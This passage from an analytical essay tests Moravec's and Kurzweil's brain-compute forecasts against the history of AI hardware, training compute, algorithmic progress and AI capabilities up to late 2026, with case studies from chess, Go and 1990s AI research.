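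The machine could have run a large language model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the machine could have produced 15 tokens a second, faster than most people read. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a fifth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, to produce ten tokens a second. Long documents and long chains of reasoning would need more computation. Still, if such a model counts as human-level, running one did not strictly require Moravec's 10^14 operations per second.

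Training is much harder. In a year, the machine would perform

3 × 10^12 operations per second × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^20 operations.

By the rules of thumb in the section before last, that is enough to train a model of about 900 million parameters on 18 billion tokens, if somebody could have collected that much text in 1998. Such a model would write fluently but be far from human-level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. That round upper figure is a million times the number of operations the 1998 machine could do in a year.

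Better methods might eventually close that gap. By one estimate, they cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7 million in eight years, enough to close the gap. Around 2034, someone could then train a model as good as most of Anthropic's 2026 models with no more compute than a 1998 supercomputer could supply in a year. That would refute the claim that models of this quality strictly require 10^26 operations, or anything close to it.

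Human-level AI may not strictly require 10^26 operations. If Moravec was right that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 operations per second, it performs about 10^23 in a person's first thirty years, a thousand times fewer. This leaves out the work evolution did in shaping the newborn brain, and nobody knows how much that was. The brain is still some evidence that learning can be far more efficient, though not that as few as 10^20 operations would be enough.

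### Why better methods may not help small computers as much

The eight-year calculation assumes that a method saves as much compute in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

The researchers started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, they replaced the components of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, one at a time with older versions, measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. None of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. For example, a newer way of representing each word's position in a sentence reduced it by a factor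 of 1.44.

They also found that the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced in language work after 2017. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. They measured each network's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, and subtracted the part that no model could avoid. The remaining error fell as compute (C) grew:

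- transformer: error proportional to C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error proportional to C^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect on the compute required. Halving the remaining error takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows roughly 18-fold each time the error halves. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the easiest target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it extrapolates to 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

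Extending the curves to 2023's training runs, at about 10^22 operations, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, two changes whose value depends on scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain they expect from Moore's law in ten years.

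The table shows how long it would take to close a million-fold gap at different rates of improvement.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly gain | Years to gain a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent estimate | 6 | 8 |
| Earlier estimate, efficiency doubling every 8 months | 2.8 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^22 operations | 2.1 | 19 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 operations | 1.3 | 51 |

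The 1998 supercomputer's 10^20 operations fall between the last two rows. If progress continued as it did from 2012 to 2023, bringing a 2026 model within that machine's reach would take between two and five decades, rather than eight years.

These figures are very uncertain because they were extrapolated a long way from tiny experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, and another way of making the same change gave an even wider range. They also found little earlier work on how LSTMs improve with scale, so better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap. Their study covers methods only up to 2023.

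The last row also calls for caution because AI companies wanted methods that worked on large computers and had little reason to look for ones that worked well only on small computers. Slow progress at 10^16 operations may partly reflect this lack of interest. Nobody has shown that human-level AI strictly needs anything like today's compute, and the re-runs of chess and digit reading suggest that first estimates of the requirement are usually too high. But the best evidence on language models gives no reason to expect the requirement to fall to 1998 levels soon.

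### Could researchers have found the methods sooner?

The re-runs so far can't show whether the computing power was historically necessary, because they all used methods that people discovered later, mostly on faster machines. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the writer Gwern Branwen concedes that with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers years earlier, and that those results would have justified spending more. But he argues that researchers could find those techniques only by running many experiments that failed, which nobody would fund on a supercomputer, so the discoveries had to wait until each experiment cost almost nothing.

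Gwern adds that small computers made the wrong methods look best. When compute and data are scarce, researchers can get better results by building human knowledge into a program than by letting a general network learn. The general network would work better on a much larger computer, but nobody can see that yet, so it attracts little money and few researchers. Its poor results then seem to justify the neglect. He thinks inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference, because no networks were large enough to make it useful.

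Karpathy's re-run shows how much the speed of experiments matters. At three days per run, one workstation of 1989 could train the digit network about 120 times in a year. His laptop could do that many runs in three hours. He spent an afternoon trying one change after another to improve the network, and some of them, such as a miniature transformer, didn't work. The same trials would have taken a researcher in 1989 weeks.

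Gundlach and colleagues independently support the claim that results from small computers can be misleading. They warn that an improvement whose value grows with scale may look modest in small trials, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale but better at large scale. A researcher who tested a transformer only on a small computer might therefore have reasonably decided that it wasn't worth pursuing.

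The opposing view is that better theory could have replaced all these trials. McCarthy thought in 1976 that existing computers were already good enough and that the field lacked ideas. Gwern replies that the field had plenty of ideas but no way of telling the good ones from the bad ones. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), by the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, traces AI theory back to 1931. But to replace trial and error, a theory would have had to predict which designs would work in networks that nobody could yet afford to build.

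The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues also provide the best evidence for McCarthy's side. They showed that transformers improve faster than LSTMs by training a series of small networks of increasing size and comparing the slopes. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, which a supercomputer of 1998 could have performed in less than a day. A researcher who had the transformer and knew what to plot could therefore have seen its promise about twenty years early. The researchers of 1998 had neither the transformer nor a reason to run that comparison.

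The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is a more mixed case. The version published in 2020 recommended too little text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers blamed this partly on the small test models, which more compute would have fixed. Those researchers also blamed an incomplete parameter count and a badly chosen training setting, which more careful work could have avoided without more compute.

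On balance, historical necessity has better support than strict necessity. It explains why people who had the basic idea of a neural network for decades didn't build anything impressive with it, and it fits both Karpathy's and Gundlach's results. The main evidence against it is that some crucial experiments could have run on machines that already existed, so a luckier or better-guided group might have saved years.

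Gwern's argument also doesn't support Moravec's particular threshold. The argument depends on the price of an experiment, and Gwern thinks the breakthrough came once a single graphics processor, a chip made for video games, was enough to try out ideas and set records. In 2012 such a chip performed about 10^12 operations per second, a hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Researchers may well have needed cheap compute to discover deep learning, but not a computer as powerful as the brain.

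## Testing whether the computing power was sufficient

We can test sufficiency by finding when computers reached the power that each forecaster thought would match the brain, then counting the years until human-level AI. Moravec estimated this power at 10^13 operations per second in 1988 and 10^14 in 1998, and Kurzweil estimated it at 2 × 10^16. In December 2026 no AI system could do the full range of human intellectual work, so the test gives only a minimum delay for each estimate. These minimums are enough to reject the claim that reaching this much computing power leads immediately to human-level AI, and some versions of the claim that it does so after a delay.

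### When computers reached the brain estimates

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a very large set of equations, a test called Linpack. The table shows the first machine to exceed each figure on that test. The last column gives an estimate of when $1,000 buys the same speed.

| Operations per second | First supercomputer above it | Measured speed (64-bit) | When $1,000 buys it (estimate) |
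|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | Earth Simulator, June 2002 | 3.6 × 10^13 | By 2017 at the earliest estimate, 2026 at the latest |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | Blue Gene/L, March 2005 | 1.35 × 10^14 | 2020 to 2031 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 2033 to 2044 |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *TOP500 Supercomputers for June 2002* (2002) reports that Japan's Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the next machine, ASCI White. The Earth Simulator reached 10^13 six years before Yudkowsky's date of 2008. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists Blue Gene/L at 1.37 × 10^14, slightly above the speed the US nuclear weapons agency announced in *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005). According to TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), China's Tianhe-2 was nearly twice as fast as the previous leader, Titan.

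Some of these dates would be earlier if we used theoretical peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) lists a peak speed of 1.2 × 10^13 for ASCI White, along with its measured speed. Titan and another American machine, Sequoia, had peaks above 2 × 10^16 before Tianhe-2 appeared. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer of that power in 2010, so his forecast was off by at most three years.

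The number format matters more. TOP500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, as Tom's Hardware notes. Neural networks can use much shorter numbers, which chips process faster. The American supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.67 × 10^19 operations per second on a test that mixes short and long numbers. According to IT-Online, that is 9.2 times its standard score.

The speed of the fastest machine on the list in 2026, China's LineShine, varies widely between tests. TOP500 (2026) lists it at 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second on Linpack, or 110 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. On the mixed test it reaches 7.9 × 10^18, about 400 times his figure. But on another test, which requires moving far more data for each calculation, it reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 (Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026)). That is barely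 above Kurzweil's figure, and El Capitan, in second place, falls short of it. If the brain's work resembles this test, supercomputers matched Kurzweil's figure only in 2026. Linpack is a better guide for neural networks, though, because they spend most of their time on similar arithmetic.

The dates for $1,000 hardware are much less certain. AI Impacts estimated that in 2017 a dollar of cheap hardware bought between 0.3 billion and 30 billion operations per second, without specifying a number format. So $1,000 bought between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^13. The table assumes that the computing power $1,000 buys has since grown 1.5-fold a year, the rate implied by Roodman and Bye's comparison of AI and compute prices. If AI Impacts' figures leave out short-number arithmetic altogether, a ninefold gain like El Capitan's would bring each date forward by five or six years. Even then, $1,000 would not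 have bought 2 × 10^16 operations per second by the end of 2026.

### The slowdown in price-performance

Both forecasters expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling about every year, which would mean a tenfold gain roughly every three years. AI Impacts found that a tenfold gain had taken about four years over the long run, but was taking 10 to 16 years by 2017. At a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, it takes just under six years.

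Moravec considered the possibility of a slowdown in his 1998 paper. He recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had written many articles arguing that chips could hardly shrink any further, and that progress then sped up. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, he expected the industry to find solutions again. He thought existing techniques would last another decade, and that components based on quantum effects would then make progress even faster. He was right that chips would keep shrinking, but computing power per dollar grew more slowly than before.

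The slowdown hurt Kurzweil's hardware forecast more than Moravec's. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020, or 2023 in his mathematical model, and on the estimates above he was at least ten years too early. Moravec's forecast of 10^14 operations per second in home computers before 2030 may still come true, mainly because he thought the brain did less computing than Kurzweil did.

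Slower growth in computing power also weakens Moravec and Kurzweil's argument that large errors in their estimates of the brain's computing power hardly matter. Their estimates differ 200-fold. If computing power doubled every year, it would grow by that much in less than eight years, but this would take 13 years at 1.5-fold growth a year and between 23 and 37 years at the rate AI Impacts found for 2017.

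### How close AI was to human level in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI could do some intellectual work better than almost anyone. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but no mathematician had proved the hypothesis without AI.

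Wider measures also show rapid progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks, and the models still fail half of the 27-hour ones.

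The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to testing the full range of human work. It gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which still falls short of the professional standard on most projects.

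AI systems are also poor at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

If human-level AI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, it had therefore not arrived by December 2026. But the score rose from 2.5% to 41% in thirteen months, so AI may soon meet that standard, and any verdict on delayed sufficiency could change within a few years.

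### How long the delay has been

| Operations per second | Full years since the first supercomputer | Deadline with a 20-year delay | Deadline with a 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 24 | 2022, missed | 2032 |
| 10^14 | 21 | 2025, missed | 2035 |
| 2 × 10^16 | 13 | 2033 | 2043 |

Someone who believes that human-level AI follows as soon as there is enough computing power could object that nobody used these supercomputers for AI. The Earth Simulator belonged to a Japanese agency for marine and earth science, and Blue Gene/L helped maintain nuclear weapons.

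By 2020, however, an AI company had used more computing power than either of Moravec's figures and still had not reached human-level AI. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced that year, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day. Even spread over a whole year, the training would have averaged 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's 1998 figure. If it took less than six months, it also exceeded Kurzweil's figure. GPT-3 could write fluent text and learn simple new tasks from a few examples, but Gwern, who admired it greatly, still called it "an idiot savant of text". Immediate sufficiency is therefore false for Moravec's figures, and almost certainly for Kurzweil's.

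Delayed sufficiency has done better. If we count from the first supercomputer to reach each figure, a 20-year delay was too short for both of Moravec's figures, though human-level AI in the next few years would arrive only slightly after the later deadline. A 30-year delay could still be right for all three figures.

But neither Moravec nor Kurzweil counted from the first supercomputer. Moravec thought human-level AI would make economic sense only once the hardware cost about $1,000, and he allowed roughly ten years after that. If $1,000 buys 10^14 operations per second between 2020 and 2031, his deadline falls between 2030 and 2041, a range that includes his own forecast of 2040.

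Kurzweil's schedule is no longer consistent. He expected human-level AI about nine years after the $1,000 computer, which on the estimates above would put it in the 2040s or early 2050s, yet he still forecasts it for 2029. If it does arrive in 2029, his date will be right, but he will have been wrong that the $1,000 computer would come first.

This could happen because AI companies are willing to pay far more than $1,000. Grace (2015) estimated the price of matching Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power, and said forecasters also need to know how much anyone is likely to pay. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and thought models several times larger would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

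Cheap hardware mattered at the start of the boom. Gwern points out that a graduate student trained the image-recognition program that won a famous contest in 2012 on two graphics processors, which launched at $500 each, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500 in total. That is close to the price at which Moravec expected AI research to take off. But the two chips together performed at most about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain.

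### Repeating the test with training compute

To turn the brain estimates into totals that we can compare with training compute, we can multiply them by thirty years, or about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds:

- at Moravec's figure, 10^14 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^23 operations
- at Kurzweil's figure, 2 × 10^16 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

Moravec's factory computer gives another threshold. In a year it would perform 10^17 × 3.2 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations.

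| Threshold | Operations | When a real training run passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years at Moravec's figure | 10^23 | By 2018 (AlphaGo Zero, about 1.6 × 10^23) |
| A year on Moravec's factory computer | 3 × 10^24 | By 2026 at the latest |
| Thirty years at Kurzweil's figure | 2 × 10^25 | By 2026 at the latest |

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute, or 3.1 × 10^23 operations. The evidence for the two larger thresholds is Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations. This implies that at least one took more than 10^26, which is five times the highest threshold in the table.

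A total of 10^23 operations was clearly not immediately sufficient for human-level AI. AlphaGo Zero's training used more computation than the brain performs in thirty years by Moravec's estimate, but it could only play Go. The two larger thresholds are harder to judge because the table gives only the latest possible date at which each was reached. Kurzweil's estimate is the most favourable to the sufficiency claim, because if it is right, AI companies may have had a lifetime's worth of compute for only a few years, and human-level AI could still follow after a fairly short delay.

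A lifetime of computation may be the wrong threshold, though, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the newborn brain. Some forecasters have therefore tried to add up all the computation done by our ancestors' brains. Yudkowsky recalls one such estimate as about 10^43 operations, but says he has forgotten the exact exponent. If human-level AI needs anything like that much, no company has come anywhere near it, and the claim that computing power is sufficient is still untested. We can't settle the question from the brain alone, because the plausible thresholds differ by a factor of about 10^20.

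Compute was not enough without data to learn from. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of compute, but GPT-3 could do far more kinds of things because it had learned from a huge collection of internet text. The image-recognition program of 2012 also needed a large collection of images that people had labelled. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that the ideas already existed and that the field lacked labelled data, compute and the conviction to use them. In Hanson and Moravec's exchange (1998), Moravec had already written that human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second.

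### Can a brain estimate give a date at all?

Yudkowsky objected to brain estimates in 2021, arguing that the arrival of AI depends on how fast computing power grows, how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec graphed only computing power. As people learn more, the requirement falls, while the available computing power rises. Human-level AI becomes possible when the available computing power meets the requirement, but nobody can predict that date from the growth of computing power alone.

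Yudkowsky also compares computation with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, so matching the brain's operations per second is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

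This comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, who based his figure for the retina on working programs that did a similar job. The objection is much stronger against his step from the retina to the whole brain, because nobody had programs that did what the rest of the brain does.

One of the two defences Yudkowsky gives his imaginary Moravec is that evolution works blindly, so human engineers with as much computing power should not find the task very hard. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, supercomputers should already have been better at matching spiders' vision and agility. This is a fair point about what engineers knew how to do in 1988, when the conversation is set, though few people were using supercomputers to control robots.

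The other defence is that even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only ten years. That was reasonable while computing power per dollar doubled every year. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes 17 years. At the slower rate that AI Impacts found, it takes 30 to 48 years.

Another character, whom Yudkowsky wrote as a foil, suggests using the estimate only to set wide limits. Human-level AI would be unlikely while the best supercomputers did 10^7 operations per second, and would very probably exist once they did 10^19. El Capitan has now passed the upper limit on the mixed-format test, although LineShine's Linpack speed is only about a fifth of that limit. So even a range covering a factor of a trillion may have been too narrow.

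Carl Shulman, who wrote the 2010 paper on hardware and software with Sandberg, defended Moravec in the comments below Yudkowsky's post. He pointed out that the compute used in AI had grown by many factors of ten and the amount of human work by only a few, so he argued that forecasters should pay most attention to compute. He thought Moravec's method looked good for such a hard problem. Shulman accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and that neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had foreseen the slowdown in hardware. But he noted that an AI boom was under way, that it depended heavily on compute, and that it was happening at roughly the amounts of compute Moravec had pointed to. He added that Moravec had never expected a single lifetime's worth of compute to be enough.

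Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, pointed out that even if the number of researchers stays the same, their methods keep improving, because each year's discoveries add to those of earlier years. The slow growth in human work therefore doesn't show that better methods contributed little.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which forecasting method would have done better. Moravec's 1998 paper allows one comparison. Moravec reported that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. Given what AI could do in 2026, his forecast looks much better than theirs.

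However, one good forecast is limited evidence for a method, especially when its author had already given several other dates. Two of Moravec's assumptions were also wrong, but the errors partly cancelled out. Hardware became cheaper more slowly than he expected, which should have delayed AI, but companies spent far more than $1,000 on each system, which brought it forward. Yudkowsky is right that an estimate of the brain's computing power can't date human-level AI to within a few years, but the estimate was still useful, as Shulman argues, because it led Moravec to expect human-level AI in the first half of this century when many experts did not.

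### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec also predicted which abilities computers would master first. In his 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape and the growing power of computers to rising water. Arithmetic and memorising facts were lowlands, which had been covered decades before. Chess and theorem proving were foothills, which the water was just reaching. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were peaks, which he expected it to cover within another half century, by about 2048.

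Computers have overtaken humans at chess and theorem proving, the "foothills" in Moravec's metaphor, roughly as he predicted. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov, and in 1996 a program called EQP had proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It took another thirty years to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis, so theorem proving was much harder for computers than chess.

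Computers have acquired some of the skills on the peaks earlier than the picture suggests they should. Language models can hold a conversation on almost any subject, and Moravec said in 2026 that they had passed the Turing test sooner than he expected. At least in writing, computers became good at social interaction before they could prove the hardest theorems. They have also made progress in locomotion. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. However, driving is only one kind of movement, and it doesn't require a computer to control hands.

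Moravec's timetable for robots did worse. He expected general-purpose robots with minds like a lizard's by 2010. In 2004, he wrote that Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, was building vehicles that navigated by sight and had about the brainpower of a guppy. But no robot on sale in 2010 had anything like a lizard's range of abilities.

The timetable depended on a theory about how machines would become intelligent. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec wrote that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious, and that engineers would have to build it from the bottom up, as evolution had, starting with seeing and moving. Language models instead learned to write, program and do mathematics from text, without first learning to see or move. Engineers have since used them to help control robots. In SayCan,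 a system Gwern describes, a language model plans the steps by which a robot finds a can of Coke and brings it to someone.

The available data probably also affected when computers acquired each ability. The internet holds an enormous amount of writing for a program to learn from, but very few records of what a hand feels as it picks something up. Moravec's picture leaves this out, because its water has a single level and an ability's height alone decides when computers acquire it.

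## Testing whether computing power was the binding constraint before 2012

Compute was the binding constraint on AI in a given period if spending a little more on it would have advanced the field more than spending the same money on researchers, data or anything else. Nobody ran an experiment to compare these before 2012. The best substitutes are cases where researchers got much faster computers but kept roughly the same methods, and cases where fields with similar methods had very different computers.

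Moravec's 1998 paper describes two cases. Most AI researchers used computers of about the same speed for thirty years, until their computers suddenly got faster. Chess programmers, by contrast, had some of the fastest machines in the world the whole time.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed close to 1 MIPS. The table follows his account, and its price for the 1970s comes from a chapter summary, *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998).

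| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

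Computers got cheaper, but laboratories also spent less on each one, so the machines they used did not get faster. Military funding fell sharply after the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the early 1980s, many more groups had to share it. By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, and their computers began to get faster. AI programs could use 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

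In those years computers began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Moravec wrote that "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting." If old ideas start to work on new machines, compute is probably what they lacked. For example, the theorem prover EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to find its famous proof in 1996. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years.

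But some of the progress in the 1990s came from data and new ways of using it, not just from more compute. Speech recognisers learned from hundreds of hours of recordings, and Moravec himself noted that learning programs set the many parameters of a 100-MIPS program better than overworked programmers could.

The plateau also applied only to the speed of a single program. A whole laboratory had once shared a PDP-10, but by the mid-1980s many researchers had their own workstations. If twenty people had shared the PDP-10, a researcher with a workstation now had about twenty times as much computing. This counts against the view that AI was mainly held back by the difficulty of running experiments, because experiments became much easier to run in the 1980s while, by Moravec's account, the field stood still.

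AI researchers also did not always act as if speed was what they needed most. If they had badly needed faster computers, they might have bought fewer and paid more for each. Moravec thought that researchers kept using computers that ran at 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) mainly because they had no choice, but partly from habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been good enough.

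### Chess, which kept its supercomputers

Computer chess had no such plateau. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored it at various times because a winning program was excellent advertising. In Moravec's account, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold.

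Chess also allows an almost clean test of how much speed improves play, because a program can play against a slower copy of itself. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes how Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran this test in the 1970s with his program Belle. Looking one level further ahead added about 200 rating points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. Each extra level takes about six times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed added roughly 260 points in that range.

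The Deep Blue team planned its hardware on a slightly lower figure of 200 points for each tenfold increase, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). At that rate, a ten-million-fold increase, or seven tenfold steps, would add 1,400 points, about three quarters of the 1,900 that chess programs gained. The estimate is rough because the value of speed changes with the level of play.

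Moravec credited the rest to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Some of the speed also came from ideas. Deep Blue was about 3,000 times as fast at chess as at other tasks because its designers knew how to build the rules of chess into special chips. A modern program on a 1994 desktop can match Kasparov, so better software could have replaced much of the speed.

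Chess is therefore good evidence that faster machines helped, but its implications for the rest of AI are less clear. Its prestige attracted more talented programmers and more computers than other AI problems got. It also has exact rules, and looking further ahead reliably improves play. Even on the same machine, results depended heavily on the task. Arthur Samuel's draughts program and IBM's first full chess program both ran on the IBM 704, but the draughts program beat the champion of Connecticut while the chess program played terribly.

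Go was a less straightforward case because extra computing power and a better algorithm both helped. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by Go programs had doubled about every year since 1990. In 2006 the programs improved greatly with a new method, Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move largely by playing out many simulated games. It brought them up to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. Two years later MoGo's developers ran the method on supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional.

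### Whose computer, and which fields?

In 1998, Hanson made two objections to Moravec's argument, one of which was that Moravec had not explained whose computer he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by sacking most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, which Moravec did not want. If it depends on the fastest computer that any AI researcher can use, the plateau might not have existed, because some laboratories had Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors working at once.

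Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a proper supercomputer, and that he had tried a Connection Machine himself. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made it, and tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to align two grids, and the processors communicated slowly, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have provided the same speed more cheaply and conveniently.

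Moravec's reply is fairly good, though it depends mostly on one program. It also fits the recollection of a founder of Thinking Machines, who told Web of Stories that people did use the machine for neural networks but that it was thousands of times too slow. However, Moravec weakened his case by mentioning that he had sometimes run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks, over the holidays. Three dozen 20-MIPS workstations would have given him 720 MIPS, so a patient researcher could get far more computing power than usual if the program did not have to control a robot in real time.

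Moravec also recalled that robotics groups had spent decades trying to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision. Each attempt took about five years to produce a usable machine, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. The groups' long effort to get more computing power is good evidence that a lack of it was holding back robot vision.

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields, which were mainly chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought slow computers were the problem there. They had gone into fields where they thought the problem was knowledge, meaning the huge number of facts that someone had to put into a program. We can therefore infer little about those fields from progress that follows computer speed in Moravec's.

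Moravec answered that intelligence needed vast amounts of knowledge as well as fast computers. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he came close to granting Hanson's point when he wrote that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

Some evidence supports Hanson. In the same exchange, Duch brought up the Fifth Generation project, a large Japanese programme that advertised how many logical inferences its computers could make per second, and said he thought little had come of it. Another example is information extraction, or picking facts out of text. In an email that Grace quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that a student's 1979 program got about 40% of the facts right in news stories on earthquakes and a few other subjects.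 About 35 years later, the best systems scored in the mid-60s. Davis warned that the two figures are not really comparable. Still, if speed had been the main obstacle, computers thousands of times faster should have made more difference.

EQP supports Moravec's view, because proving theorems is the kind of reasoning that the other camp studied. The later success of large language models also supports it slightly. Researchers were right that their programs lacked knowledge, but wrong to think that people would have to enter it by hand, because a program with enough compute could learn it from text. But a computer twice as fast would not have made that possible in 1985.

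### Dividing the credit

Grace tried to measure how much progress came from faster computers and how much from better methods in logic puzzles, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that better methods had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the progress. In chess and Go, she attributed about half of the progress to hardware.

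Grace warned that her data were noisy and that people tend to report on methods that have improved unusually fast. Her estimates are also weakest for machine learning, the field that matters most here, because she did not separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms. She mostly found that progress in machine learning was slowing, but AI Impacts later noted that it had sped up after she wrote.

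Thompson and colleagues instead collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and measured how closely performance followed computing power. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, 49% in Go, and between 73% and 94% in weather forecasts of different lengths. The figure for protein folding was 87%, but it came from only five programs.

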